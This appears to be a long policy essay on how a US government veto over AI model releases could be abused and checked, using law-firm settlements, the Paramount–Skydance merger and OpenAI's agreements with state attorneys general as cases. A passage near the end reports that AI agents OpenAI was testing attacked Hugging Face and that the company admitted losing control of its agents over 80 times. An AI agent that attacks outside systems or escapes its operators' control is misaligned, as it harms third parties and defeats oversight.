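Two other efforts are harder to assess. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to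 ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A flat ban gives officials less to bargain with than a case-by-case veto, although someone still has to decide which models it covers. Requiring the Cabinet secretary's signature as a second approval would be a weak safeguard, because the president can dismiss the secretary.

### Safeguards borrowed from company and investment law

None of the published texts described here requires two executive officials to agree before a veto takes effect, and none gives the veto to an independent trustee. Golden shares and company charters offer models for dividing consent or placing it with a trustee, and foreign investment laws offer models for deadlines. These models fit imperfectly because they mostly concern sales and restructurings, not frequent product releases. Anthropic's court-enforcement option provides part of the check that a second signatory would, because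 the agency needs a judge's agreement to obtain a lasting remedy.

The table matches each safeguard to the abuses it could reach if it worked as intended.

| Safeguard | Main target | What gets past it | AI proposals with a version of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-key consent | Unjustified vetoes, and threats by one official | Consent-holders who obey the same leader | None for officials |
| Legislative approval | Unjustified vetoes, and wider powers taken without consent | A loyal majority | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for the definition only |
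| Independent trustee | All four abuses, in principle | A partisan appointment | None |
| Published criteria | Unjustified vetoes and favouritism | Vague grounds | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's framework |
| Disclosure | Favours hidden in the terms of a consent | Spoken bargains | Anthropic's framework, for safety documents and evaluators' reviews |
| Deadlines and sunset clauses | Stalling, and threats of a long delay | Repeated orders and routine renewals | FRONTIER Act; Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for the program only |
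| Expedited judicial review | Unjustified vetoes, and threats of a long delay | Deference, and cases that companies never bring | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's framework |

Favouritism is the hardest of the four to fit into this scheme, because most of the safeguards make a veto harder to use and favouritism consists of not using it. Multi-key consent can make favouritism easier, since one refusal is enough to spare an ally. Anthropic's equal-treatment rule would forbid it, but the framework gives rivals and the public no obvious way to make the agency act, and American courts are generally reluctant to review a decision not to enforce a law.

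None of the safeguards covers a bargain that both sides keep secret, or a threat to use some other power, such as cancelling the developer's government contracts. They also do not cover a company that decides not to criticise the president because of what happened to a competitor, since no official has done anything to that company.

### An invented case

Congress could combine the safeguards in a single law. To block a model, the commerce secretary would have to send the developer a written notice citing a violation from Anthropic's list of four and the evidence for it. The release would stop when the notice arrived. The order would lapse unless the chair of a separate safety board, who serves a fixed term, agreed to it within seven days. The secretary would have to publish the notice by day 10. The order would end on day 21 unless a court had upheld it, and the secretary could not issue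 another on the same facts.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkmoor has published a study blaming the administration for a rise in unemployment. The president's staff want to stop its next model, which would be worth $40 million a week. The outside evaluator has found no significant risk, so the secretary cannot veto it on that ground. An aide suggests claiming that the evaluator had too little access to the model.

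The attempt could end there, because the secretary has to sign a document that names a violation and may not want to defend a weak claim in public. But "sufficient" access has no fixed meaning, so a willing secretary could find a violation to name. Larkmoor receives the notice on a Monday and stops the launch.

The board's chair asks how much access evaluators had to similar models. Larkmoor's evaluator had 11 days with the model, while the evaluator of a rival model already on sale had nine. The chair refuses to sign the order, so it lapses after a week, but the delay still costs Larkmoor $40 million. If the chair's term had expired and the president had installed an acting chair, the acting chair might have signed the same afternoon.

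Suppose it did. The secretary publishes the notice on day 10, and the rival's evaluator points out that it had even less time. Members of Congress start asking questions, and the secretary might withdraw the order to end the embarrassment. But if the secretary had put the evidence in a classified annex, the published notice could be a single sentence about inadequate access, and outsiders would struggle to show that anything was wrong.

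Larkmoor appealed on the first day. The judge now has a stated violation, a legal standard and the records for both models, and can rule that the secretary treated similar models differently. Larkmoor does not have to prove that the president was angry about the study, which would be much harder. The order could survive if the judge accepted the classified annex without examining it closely. The secretary could also drop the order on day 20, before any ruling, and start again, citing a different violation. By then the delay would have cost Larkmoor about $114 million.

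These rules would still reduce the government's leverage a good deal. If the chair refused six orders in ten and each approved order lasted the full 21 days, the average delay would be 1.8 weeks, which would cost Larkmoor $72 million. If the company thought an official had an even chance of carrying out a threat, it would give up at most $36 million to avoid it. For a 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act, that maximum was $129 million.

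But Larkmoor would lose almost nothing by withdrawing the study. A more careful White House would skip the notice and have someone phone the chief executive a week before the launch to mention both the evaluator's access and the president's annoyance. If Larkmoor then took the study down, there would be nothing for the chair to refuse or the judge to review.

Congress could try to cover that call by requiring officials to put every request to delay a release in writing and publish it within a few days. Enforcement would depend on someone reporting a breach. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report safety problems or breaches of the rules, and Congress could extend that protection to employees who report official pressure. Their reports would need to go to someone outside the agency that applied the pressure. Even then, an employee would have to risk their career over a study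 that the company had agreed to withdraw.

### How the safeguards depend on one another

Expedited judicial review adds little unless officials must give written reasons and the legislature has set reasonably precise criteria. In Larkmoor's case, the judge would not have known what to test if the secretary had given no reason, and almost any reason would have passed if the law had allowed a veto whenever it served "the national interest".

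The criteria in turn depend on whoever establishes the facts. Because Anthropic's approach relies so heavily on evaluators' findings, it would give both developers and the government a reason to influence evaluators. Developers could hire lenient evaluators. The government could pressure any evaluator, strict or lenient, because the framework suggests that it might license and rate them. The framework also suggests that a government agency could eventually take over evaluation. If the agency seeking a veto also wrote the evaluation, the rule against acting on its own assessment of risk would barely constrain it.

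The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if it passes without a decision. Larkmoor's model could go on sale if the chair did nothing by the deadline, which protects a critic from a chair who stalls. But under that rule, a president who wanted to protect an ally could leave the chair's post empty, and nobody could stop the ally's model. If missing the deadline instead meant refusal, an empty post would block every developer. The law could name a stand-in whom the president does not choose, such as the board's longest-serving member.

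These checks also depend on officials having no easier way to stop a model. Anthropic's draft would block more of the alternatives than the FRONTIER Act would, and so do more to prevent a repeat of the June export order. Tech Times UK cautioned, however, that the government might keep some other legal means of responding. The draft would also leave officials with fewer ways to respond to a danger that nobody had thought to list.

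## The case against giving the state a veto

Critics of a state veto argue that safeguards cannot make it safe, because the abuse they most expect happens before any safeguard applies. If an official pressures a company by phone and the company gives in, there is no order to publish, no request for a second signature and no ruling to appeal. These critics would rather deal with dangerous models some other way than give officials the power to stop a named company's product. They also distrust the government's role in restraining itself, since it appoints many of the people who apply the safeguards and argues in court about what the safeguards mean.

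These critics come from several political directions. The Center for American Progress sees the June export letter as a standing threat to every AI developer. *WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Strike Down Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (2026), from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, objects to a government singling out companies for punishment. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, argues on the technology blog Techdirt that giving in to a threat only invites another. All three critics were attacking particular uses of power, and some might accept a well-designed veto. The last two were writing about law firms, which supply the best recent evidence of how American businesses respond to threats from the White House.

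### The 2025 orders against law firms

In March 2025 President Trump began signing executive orders against large law firms associated with his political rivals. The orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also affected the firms' clients, because government contractors would have had to disclose whether they had hired one of the firms.

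Four law firms sued and nine made deals, which Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) valued at $940 million in free legal services.

| Firms | Executive order against the firm | Response | Result or reported pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | Yes | Sued | Judges permanently barred the orders |
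| Paul Weiss | Yes, withdrawn after a week | Settled | $40 million |
| Skadden, Willkie, Milbank, Cadwalader | No | Settled | $100 million each |
| Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | No | Settled | $125 million each |

The deals covered more than free work. *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms allowing them to avoid prospect* (2025) reported that the five firms whose deals the White House announced on one Friday in April 2025 had to disavow "illegal" diversity considerations in hiring and accept clients regardless of their politics. In return, the administration withdrew letters in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had demanded information about hiring at four of them. Members of Congress (2025) described Willkie's deal as $100 million of free work and changes to personnel policy in exchange for Trump's promise not to issue an order.

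Four of the five firms in the table that received a formal order went to court, while all eight that were only threatened settled. Critics would predict this, since a company can challenge a formal order in court but not a threat. But the table would omit any firm that ignored a threat and heard no more about it, so the share of threatened firms that settle is probably lower than these figures suggest.

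The administration appealed its four losses. On March 2, 2026, it told the federal appeals court in Washington that it would drop the case, but changed its mind the next day. The court let the appeal continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard arguments on May 14. The appeal was still pending on July 17, when *Trump administration discloses subpoenas to law firms in fight with US lawyer* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026) reported on a related lawsuit.

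### Why firms with strong cases settled

Slow courts do not explain why Paul Weiss became the first firm to settle. Perkins Coie sued over the president's order against it on March 11, 2025. Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025) reports that the next day Judge Beryl Howell compared that order to the Queen of Hearts shouting "Off with their heads". She temporarily blocked much of it. When Trump signed an order against Paul Weiss on March 14, the firm already knew how quickly a judge might help, but it still settled within a week.

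The order would have kept Paul Weiss from representing many clients before the federal government, and the firm settled to avoid the damage to its business, according to a New York Times report quoted by Political Wire. Brad Karp, who then chaired the firm, told its lawyers that a court could block the order but could not erase it, because clients would still think the firm was out of favour. In the concession model, the loss stops when relief arrives, but Karp's point was that it could continue afterwards. An AI developer has the same problem if a bank or hospital stops using its model to avoid a quarrel with the White House. By the time a judge rules, the customer may have moved its work to a competitor and have little reason to move back.

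The firms also gave up little. Some told Congress that they had promised nothing beyond the free work they already planned to do, according to Above the Law (2025), a legal news site that mocked them for it. Kirkland, the first of the nine to give lawmakers figures, reported 6,491 hours of free work for federal agencies and for an investment entity tied to a trade deal with Japan. It valued this work at $11.8 million, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). Elias's *Big Law sold out to save itself* reports that the firm also estimated it had done $18.7 million of work for outside clients in causes Trump had listed. After 19 months, the two amounts came to about 24% of the $125 million pledge.

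Kirkland disputes that it gave in to coercion. It told Congress that it could still turn down any matter (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), and it later refused requests to work on the renaming of the Kennedy Center and to represent a group supporting Trump's planned triumphal arch. Those refusals count in its favour, but free work connected with a trade deal looks more like a favour to the government itself than like the causes the White House announced, which included helping veterans and fighting antisemitism.

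Each settlement also made it harder for the next firm to hold out, because clients worried about hiring a firm in disfavour could leave one that was fighting the president for an equally good one that had settled. If all thirteen firms had sued, those clients would have had fewer places to go. The eight remaining deals followed within about three weeks of the first. Paul Clement, who represented the four firms on appeal, told the judges that the White House had "shouted from the rooftops" about its orders partly to get other firms to negotiate.

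The threats seem to have led large firms to decline work that no order mentioned, and nobody can appeal those decisions. Large firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies, according to the legal writer David Lat, whom Masnick cites. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* found that small firms, which are less afraid of retribution, handle an outsize share of such cases.

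Quick access to a judge, perhaps the strongest single safeguard, did not stop nine wealthy law firms full of litigators from making deals with the president. An AI developer has at least as much to lose from angering officials, and less experience of suing. Still, this evidence doesn't prove that safeguards would fail for AI. The four firms that sued won, and no statute required the president to cite a specific violation, get a second signature or give a firm notice. Such rules might have made the threats less believable.

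### How a government can weaken the safeguards

If Congress required officials to record every request they make to a developer, the rule would not cover requests from people outside government. Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, negotiated the law firms' deals without being a government employee, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign*. Congress could extend the rule to anyone speaking on the president's behalf, but then someone would have to prove that a friend of the president was speaking for him.

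Getting the facts afterwards has been slow. The American Bar Association sued in June 2025 over what it calls an unlawful policy of punishing law firms, and asked for communications involving Epshteyn. The Justice Department resisted and instead sent subpoenas to 14 law firms, saying the association should get the documents from them. Some firms that had settled feared that resisting would bring a new executive order, according to a person quoted in the New York Times report that Masnick discusses. In October 2026 the association was still trying to serve Epshteyn with a subpoena, as Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says* reported. An outside group can therefore challenge a pattern of threats even when the targets keep quiet, but after 16 months the association had not obtained the messages.

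Congress may do better. Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026) reports that Representative Jamie Raskin said the firms can expect subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee next year. But the subpoenas depend on the president's party having lost the House, and they will come almost two years after the deals.

A government can also argue that a safeguard does not apply to it. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said courts could not review the president's decision to revoke a security clearance, whatever the reason, even if the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Two of the three judges seemed sceptical. The third, Neomi Rao, was uneasy about trial judges supervising clearance decisions "in perpetuity", the ABA Journal reported. A president who lost that argument over clearances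 could still make it about classified evidence behind an AI veto.

In December 2025, the same appeals court upheld Trump's firing of members of two independent agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The members had legal protection against dismissal, which is supposed to make officials harder to pressure. One of the agencies was the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had heard Thomas Egan's appeal against the Navy. If Congress required a similar board's consent for an AI veto, it could not assume that the board's members would keep their jobs after disagreeing with the president.

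Critics can fairly say that these weaknesses reinforce one another. But the same government could also try to escape the limits on any other system for controlling AI, so the argument counts against a company-specific veto only if the alternatives give officials less power to abuse.

### Other ways to stop a dangerous model

The alternatives differ mainly in who has to act first and what happens to the model if nobody does.

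Lawmakers write a general rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, before they know whose model will break it. Each developer has to comply, and the government steps in only when it suspects a breach. An official cannot exempt an ally without changing the rule for everyone or visibly failing to enforce it. But so few companies build frontier models that a rule written in general terms can still target one of them. In June 2026, a limit on models' hacking ability might have caught only one or two developers. Officials can also enforce a fair rule unfairly, for instance by inspecting a critic every month and an ally once a year.

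Licensing by an agency puts the burden on the developer, which cannot release a model until the agency agrees. That may suit very dangerous products, and a specialist agency could build expertise that a president's staff would lack. But licensing looks like a weak remedy for political abuse, because an official can still stall a critic's application or ask for something in return, such as the revenue share that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay for their export licences. Automatic approval after a deadline would put some of the burden back on the agency, but it could let a dangerous model through when the staff fall behind.

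Under a liability system, legal action begins with people who have already been harmed. A developer can release what it likes but must pay for the damage if a court finds it responsible, so officials have no approval to withhold or trade for favors. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $300 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer that declined to cover a model would in effect veto its release.

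The last alternative would require the government to ask a judge for an order, as Anthropic's draft bill proposes. The model stays on sale until the government has filed a case and shown some evidence, so an official can no longer impose a loss alone. A threat to sue would still worry a developer, but much less than a threat to veto. In the concession model, a company facing an even chance of a 30-week ban would give up as much as $600 million to avoid it. If the official must first persuade a judge, who would accept one groundless case in 20, that maximum falls to $30 million plus half the expected cost of fighting the case.

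This is the critics' best alternative, since it still lets the government stop a particular model before anyone is hurt. Courts can act quickly. Judge Howell acted a day after Perkins Coie sued, and federal judges can issue short-term emergency orders before hearing the other side. But a judge facing a technical dispute about a model might take longer, and hostile users could do damage while the government prepared its papers. The court would also have the same limits as the other safeguards, and would not help a developer that gave in before the government filed.

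### The leverage governments already have

Supporters of a formal veto can reply that the government had no veto over the law firms, yet it obtained pledges of $940 million by using clearances, access to buildings, contracts and employment investigations. Without a veto over AI developers, the government would still have those tools, along with export licences and the power to label a company a supply-chain risk, which the administration used against Anthropic. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at officials' request, although no statute required it to.

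Courts do not always stop the government from using its buying power, either. In October 2026 a Maryland judge refused to block an executive order requiring contractors to disavow what it calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The judge thought the challengers had not shown a likely violation of free speech. The ruling concerned a condition for all contractors rather than a punishment for one, but a developer that sells to the government could expect officials to attach conditions to its contracts too. Supporters of a veto say that if pressure is inevitable, it is better to have a law that names the official responsible and sets a time limit.

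The reply weakens the critics' case, because the law firms are both their best evidence and an example of abuse without a veto. But the state's existing leverage is uneven. A developer can give up government contracts if the conditions become intolerable, just as a law firm with few clients who need federal approvals can risk suing the president. A veto over releases would give the state power over every developer's main source of income, creating a new vulnerability for those that sell nothing to the government and export nothing.

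A formal veto reduces pressure on the others only if it replaces the existing tools. The invented law in the Larkmoor case reduced what an official could extract to $36 million. If officials could still threaten a 30-week export order, the figure would go back up to $600 million. The law would have to close the export route and any similar one, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for imminent catastrophic risks. A court-order law would need the same provision, because an official who can stop a model with a confidential letter has no reason to go before a judge.

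## Whether several consents or a legislative vote can stop one leader

Congress could require an official to get the agreement of other officials or of Congress itself, in addition to a judge's, before stopping a model. Under multi-key consent, a veto takes effect only if two or more separate consent-holders agree. This protects a developer only if at least one holder is willing to refuse the leader who wants the veto, so who chooses the holders matters more than how many there are.

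### The arithmetic of shared consent

Suppose a president wants to block a model because its developer has criticised the White House, and each official asked to approve the veto would independently agree with probability 0.4. The veto has a 40% chance of going through if it needs one official's consent, and a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) if it needs the consent of three.

Officials who work for the same president may not decide independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three simply follow the leader, and that otherwise they decide for themselves as before. The chance that the abusive veto goes through is then

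0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.532

or 53.2%. More officials of the same kind would hardly help. A hundred of them would still let the veto through half the time, because half the time they would all be following the president.

Requiring extra consents also blocks vetoes that the public needs. If each official would back a justified veto with probability 0.9, three independent officials would all agree only 72.9% of the time, and more than a quarter of the dangerous models would stay on the market. If any two of the three could impose a veto, a justified one would pass 97.2% of the time, but an abusive one would pass 35.2% of the time, not much less often than with a single official.

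| Rule | Abusive veto passes if holders are independent | Abusive veto passes if there is a 50% chance that all follow the leader | Justified veto passes if holders are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Two holders, both must agree | 16% | 58% | 81% |
| Three holders, all must agree | 6.4% | 53.2% | 72.9% |
| Three holders, any two must agree | 35.2% | 67.6% | 97.2% |

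Whether to require unanimity depends partly on how often presidents propose abusive vetoes. If 10 of every 100 proposed vetoes are abusive, replacing one independent holder with three who must all agree stops about three more abusive vetoes and about 15 more justified ones. If 50 of every 100 are abusive, the same change stops about 17 more abusive vetoes and about nine more justified ones. These counts don't measure how much harm each mistake does, and letting a catastrophic model onto the market could do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

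Unanimity also weakens threats. In the concession model, a company that would lose $40 million a week under a ban would give up as much as $480 million to avoid a 40% chance of a 30-week ban, but only up to about $77 million if the chance is 6.4%. The threat weakens only if the company believes that the holders are independent. If it thinks they will all do what the president wants, it will pay as though there were only one.

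### Appointments and deadlocks

One holder chosen by someone other than the president can be a better safeguard than several presidential appointees. Suppose two holders always obey the president and the third, an outsider, backs an abusive veto 40% of the time. If all three must agree, the abusive veto passes 40% of the time, compared with 53.2% for three presidential appointees who might all obey. A holder from the opposing party might back an abusive veto only 10% of the time, but might also refuse justified vetoes, either to embarrass the president or because the developer is a friend of the party.

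Congress has limited ways to find such an outsider. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not itself appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, because the commission enforced the law. Congress could still give holders terms that outlast a president's, or reserve seats for the opposing party. But a president who can dismiss the holders can undo a careful appointment, and *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns that power of dismissal.

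The Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of them held by one party, and needs four votes to act. Neither party can therefore use it against the other alone, but the commission often splits evenly and takes no action on a complaint. If a commission with a veto over AI models followed the same rule, it would protect critics of the president, but it would also leave a dangerous model on sale whenever its members split along party lines.

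If the law instead kept a provisional veto in force until the consent-holders agreed to lift it, a president could keep a veto in force by causing a deadlock, for example by leaving a seat empty. Sending disputes to the president, as happened when the committee reviewing Nippon Steel's bid split, removes the check. The invented law in the Larkmoor case is a better compromise because a deadlock would end the order, but only after the second consent-holder had a week to review the evidence.

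### The Paramount–Skydance merger

In 2025 Paramount, the owner of CBS, needed the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to merge with the film company Skydance, because the $8 billion deal transferred control of broadcast licences. The president nominates the FCC's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Two seats were empty that July. The remaining members were the chairman, Brendan Carr, and Olivia Trusty, both Republicans, and Anna Gomez, a Democrat.

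Trump had sued CBS in October 2024, claiming that it had deceptively edited a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. The FCC had accepted the merger application that September, and its informal 180-day review period ended in May without a decision, according to Storyboard18's *Paramount pays $16M to settle Trump lawsuit amid critical merger review*. Late on July 1, Paramount agreed to settle for $16 million. Bloomberg Government's *Paramount Settles Trump’s ‘60 Minutes’ Suit for $16 Million* (2025) reported that the money left after legal fees would go to Trump's future presidential library. The FCC approved the merger 23 days later in a two-to-one vote along party lines, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*.

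Two days before the vote, Skydance promised in writing that it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs, that its programming would include viewpoints from across the political spectrum, and that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias at CBS for at least two years. The commissioners accepted these promises in the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025). In January, the companies had told the FCC that any condition about viewpoints would be an attack on the First Amendment.

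The commissioners were inconsistent about regulating content. They refused a request from labour unions to require a certain amount of union-made programming, on the ground that the First Amendment and the Communications Act forbade it, but in the same order they accepted a promise about the political balance of CBS's output. They could point out that the FCC had approved a similar protection against editorial bias when Comcast bought NBCUniversal in 2011. They could also say that Skydance volunteered its promise, though it had waited ten months for permission to merge and so had a strong reason to offer one.

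Nobody has established that the settlement won Paramount the FCC's approval of its merger. Commissioner Gomez accused the FCC of using its power to pressure Paramount into settling a baseless case (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). Some Paramount executives saw the lawsuit as an obstacle to the merger, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *Paramount pays Trump $16 million to settle Harris lawsuit*. Paramount called the lawsuit "completely separate from, and unrelated to" the merger and the FCC's review (Axios, *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million*, 2025), and Carr also denied a connection.

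The order does little to settle whether the agency's approval was for sale. The commissioners wrote that the lawsuit was unrelated to their review, but only in a footnote rejecting motions from a small internet company that opposed the deal. A rival bidder had pointed to reports that Skydance's choice for president of the merged company was pressing Paramount to settle a complaint against CBS. Skydance denied interfering, and the commissioners dismissed the claim because news reports alone did not justify further inquiry. That rule may be sensible for an ordinary merger, but it is a poor way to examine the agency's own conduct.

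Court cases may reveal more. In *Robbins v Ellison* (2026), a Paramount shareholder alleges in a complaint that Skydance's David Ellison and his father Larry promised Trump up to $20 million in free advertising to get the merger approved. When Trump spoke of such a promise in 2025, Paramount said it knew of no commitments beyond the mediator's proposal. In a separate case, the Delaware Chancery Court recommended in June 2026 that Paramount give shareholders more board documents, according to Law360's *Paramount Told To Produce Skydance Deal Board Materials*. That case concerns whether Shari Redstone, who controlled Paramount, improperly influenced the sale.

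If there was pressure, more votes on the commission would not have stopped it. The companies could not merge until the FCC approved, so the chairman could delay them by not calling a vote, without any other commissioner's agreement. Requiring all three members to approve would have made things worse, because Gomez could then have demanded something as well. Multi-key consent protects a company only if the company may proceed unless the holders agree to stop it, because each holder can ask for a favour if the company needs their approval to proceed.

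Gomez did get the FCC's leadership to agree to a vote by every commissioner on the Paramount deal, after the agency had handled matters involving Verizon and T-Mobile behind closed doors. The public could therefore see how each commissioner voted and read a written accusation from inside the agency. A commissioner from the president's party would have been less likely to provide one.

Officials outside the federal government can be harder for a president to control. Before Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion in 2026, it reached an antitrust agreement with 12 state attorneys general, according to CBS News' *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase*. Experts quoted in Law360's *Paramount, State AGs Chose Certainty Over Merger Trial Risk* attributed the agreement partly to politics and partly to the risk that either side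 could lose in court. State attorneys general do not owe their jobs to the president, but they have their own political interests.

### The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of two states when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit that controls the company is incorporated in Delaware, where Kathy Jennings represents the interests of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and holds assets in California, where Rob Bonta supervises charities. Voters in each state elect the attorney general. Either official could have challenged the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to get both to agree not to object.

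The two officials obtained a substantial change to OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the final terms, under which the nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

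It is hard to tell how much the second official added. Both are Democrats, their offices worked together, and the main terms are nearly identical, so their decisions were probably correlated. Still, they answer to different voters and act under different laws, and a president cannot dismiss either of them.

Neither agreement gives the attorney general a veto over OpenAI's models. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Bonta's rights are more detailed. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

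- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special rights as a shareholder
- a move of either headquarters out of California

An incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period. Bonta can hire experts to examine a proposed change, and the nonprofit has to pay their reasonable costs. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Disputes about the agreement go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But when the 21 days are up, Bonta cannot stop the change by withholding consent. If OpenAI will not reconsider, the state has to find a legal ground and sue.

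This arrangement is fairly resistant to political abuse by the attorneys general. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit holds the power to halt a release, so a state official who disliked one of the company's reports could not quietly hold up its next model. It is less clear whether the arrangement protects the public. *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One is the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the other is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director.

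In the California agreement, OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties. The agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue that the company will generate there. This promise has little to do with safety, though Bonta listed it alongside safety in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). There is a respectable reason for it, since a charity is easier to supervise if it stays in the state. But the promise also benefits California's economy and gives Bonta something to show voters. If more officials must consent, each of them can ask for a similar concession.

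Both attorneys general later used their ordinary enforcement powers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Jennings's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Bonta's office had issued its own subpoena on September 30, and it sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the office is seeking court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

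The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the 2025 agreement. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had promised in the agreement to keep Bonta's office informed about its operations. If the allegations are right, that promise did not get the office the information it wanted, and the state now has to prove its case to a judge.

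### Approval votes and disapproval votes

One of the required consents can also come from the legislature, whose members the president does not appoint. The most important design choice is what happens if the legislature does not vote. A veto then ends under an approval rule but stands under a disapproval rule. Since legislatures leave most proposals without a final vote, this choice will often decide the outcome.

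Congress used to have an easier way to disapprove of executive actions, called the legislative veto. From the 1930s on, it passed laws that gave the executive a power but let one or both chambers cancel particular uses of it without the president's signature. The Supreme Court considered this device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after a student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended Chadha's deportation in 1974, but the House cancelled the suspension the next year by passing a resolution on its own, as the immigration law allowed.

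The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed a person's legal rights and duties, which is legislating. Under the Constitution, Congress can do that only if both chambers pass the same measure and present it to the president to sign or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling undermined nearly 200 laws. He argued that without the legislative veto, Congress would have to either withhold powers the government needed or hand them over with too little control.

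One of those laws was the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It lets the president declare a national emergency and use special powers from other statutes. Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding that veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives.

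*Chadha* does not prevent Congress from using approval votes, but Congress cannot give a single chamber or committee the power to cancel an order by its own vote. A law could let the president impose a veto for 30 days and provide that it ends unless both chambers pass a joint resolution to continue it. The president would readily sign that resolution, so the constitutional requirements would be met. Either chamber could end the veto by not passing the resolution, which has much the same effect as the one-house legislative veto that the Court struck down. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, discussed this kind of replacement in a 1984 lecture.

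### The votes of 2019

The dispute over Trump's border wall involved both votes to approve and votes to disapprove. Spending public money requires Congress's approval. Trump asked for $5.7 billion for the wall, and Congress provided $1.375 billion after a 35-day government shutdown. In February 2019 Trump signed that budget and, on the same day, declared a national emergency so that he could also use military construction money. Congress could stop the emergency only by voting to disapprove it.

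That May, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a separate emergency under the arms export law to avoid the usual congressional review of 22 arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Congress passed three resolutions against some of the sales and two to end the border emergency. Trump vetoed all five.

| Measure, 2019 | House vote | Senate vote | Presidential veto | Failed attempt to override |
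|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the border emergency, first attempt | 245–182 | 59–41 | March 15 | House, 248–181 |
| End the border emergency, second attempt | 236–174 | 54–41 | October 15 | Senate, 53–36 |
| Block arms sales (three resolutions) | 238–190 twice, 237–190 once | 53–45 twice, 51–45 once | July 24 | Senate, 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 |

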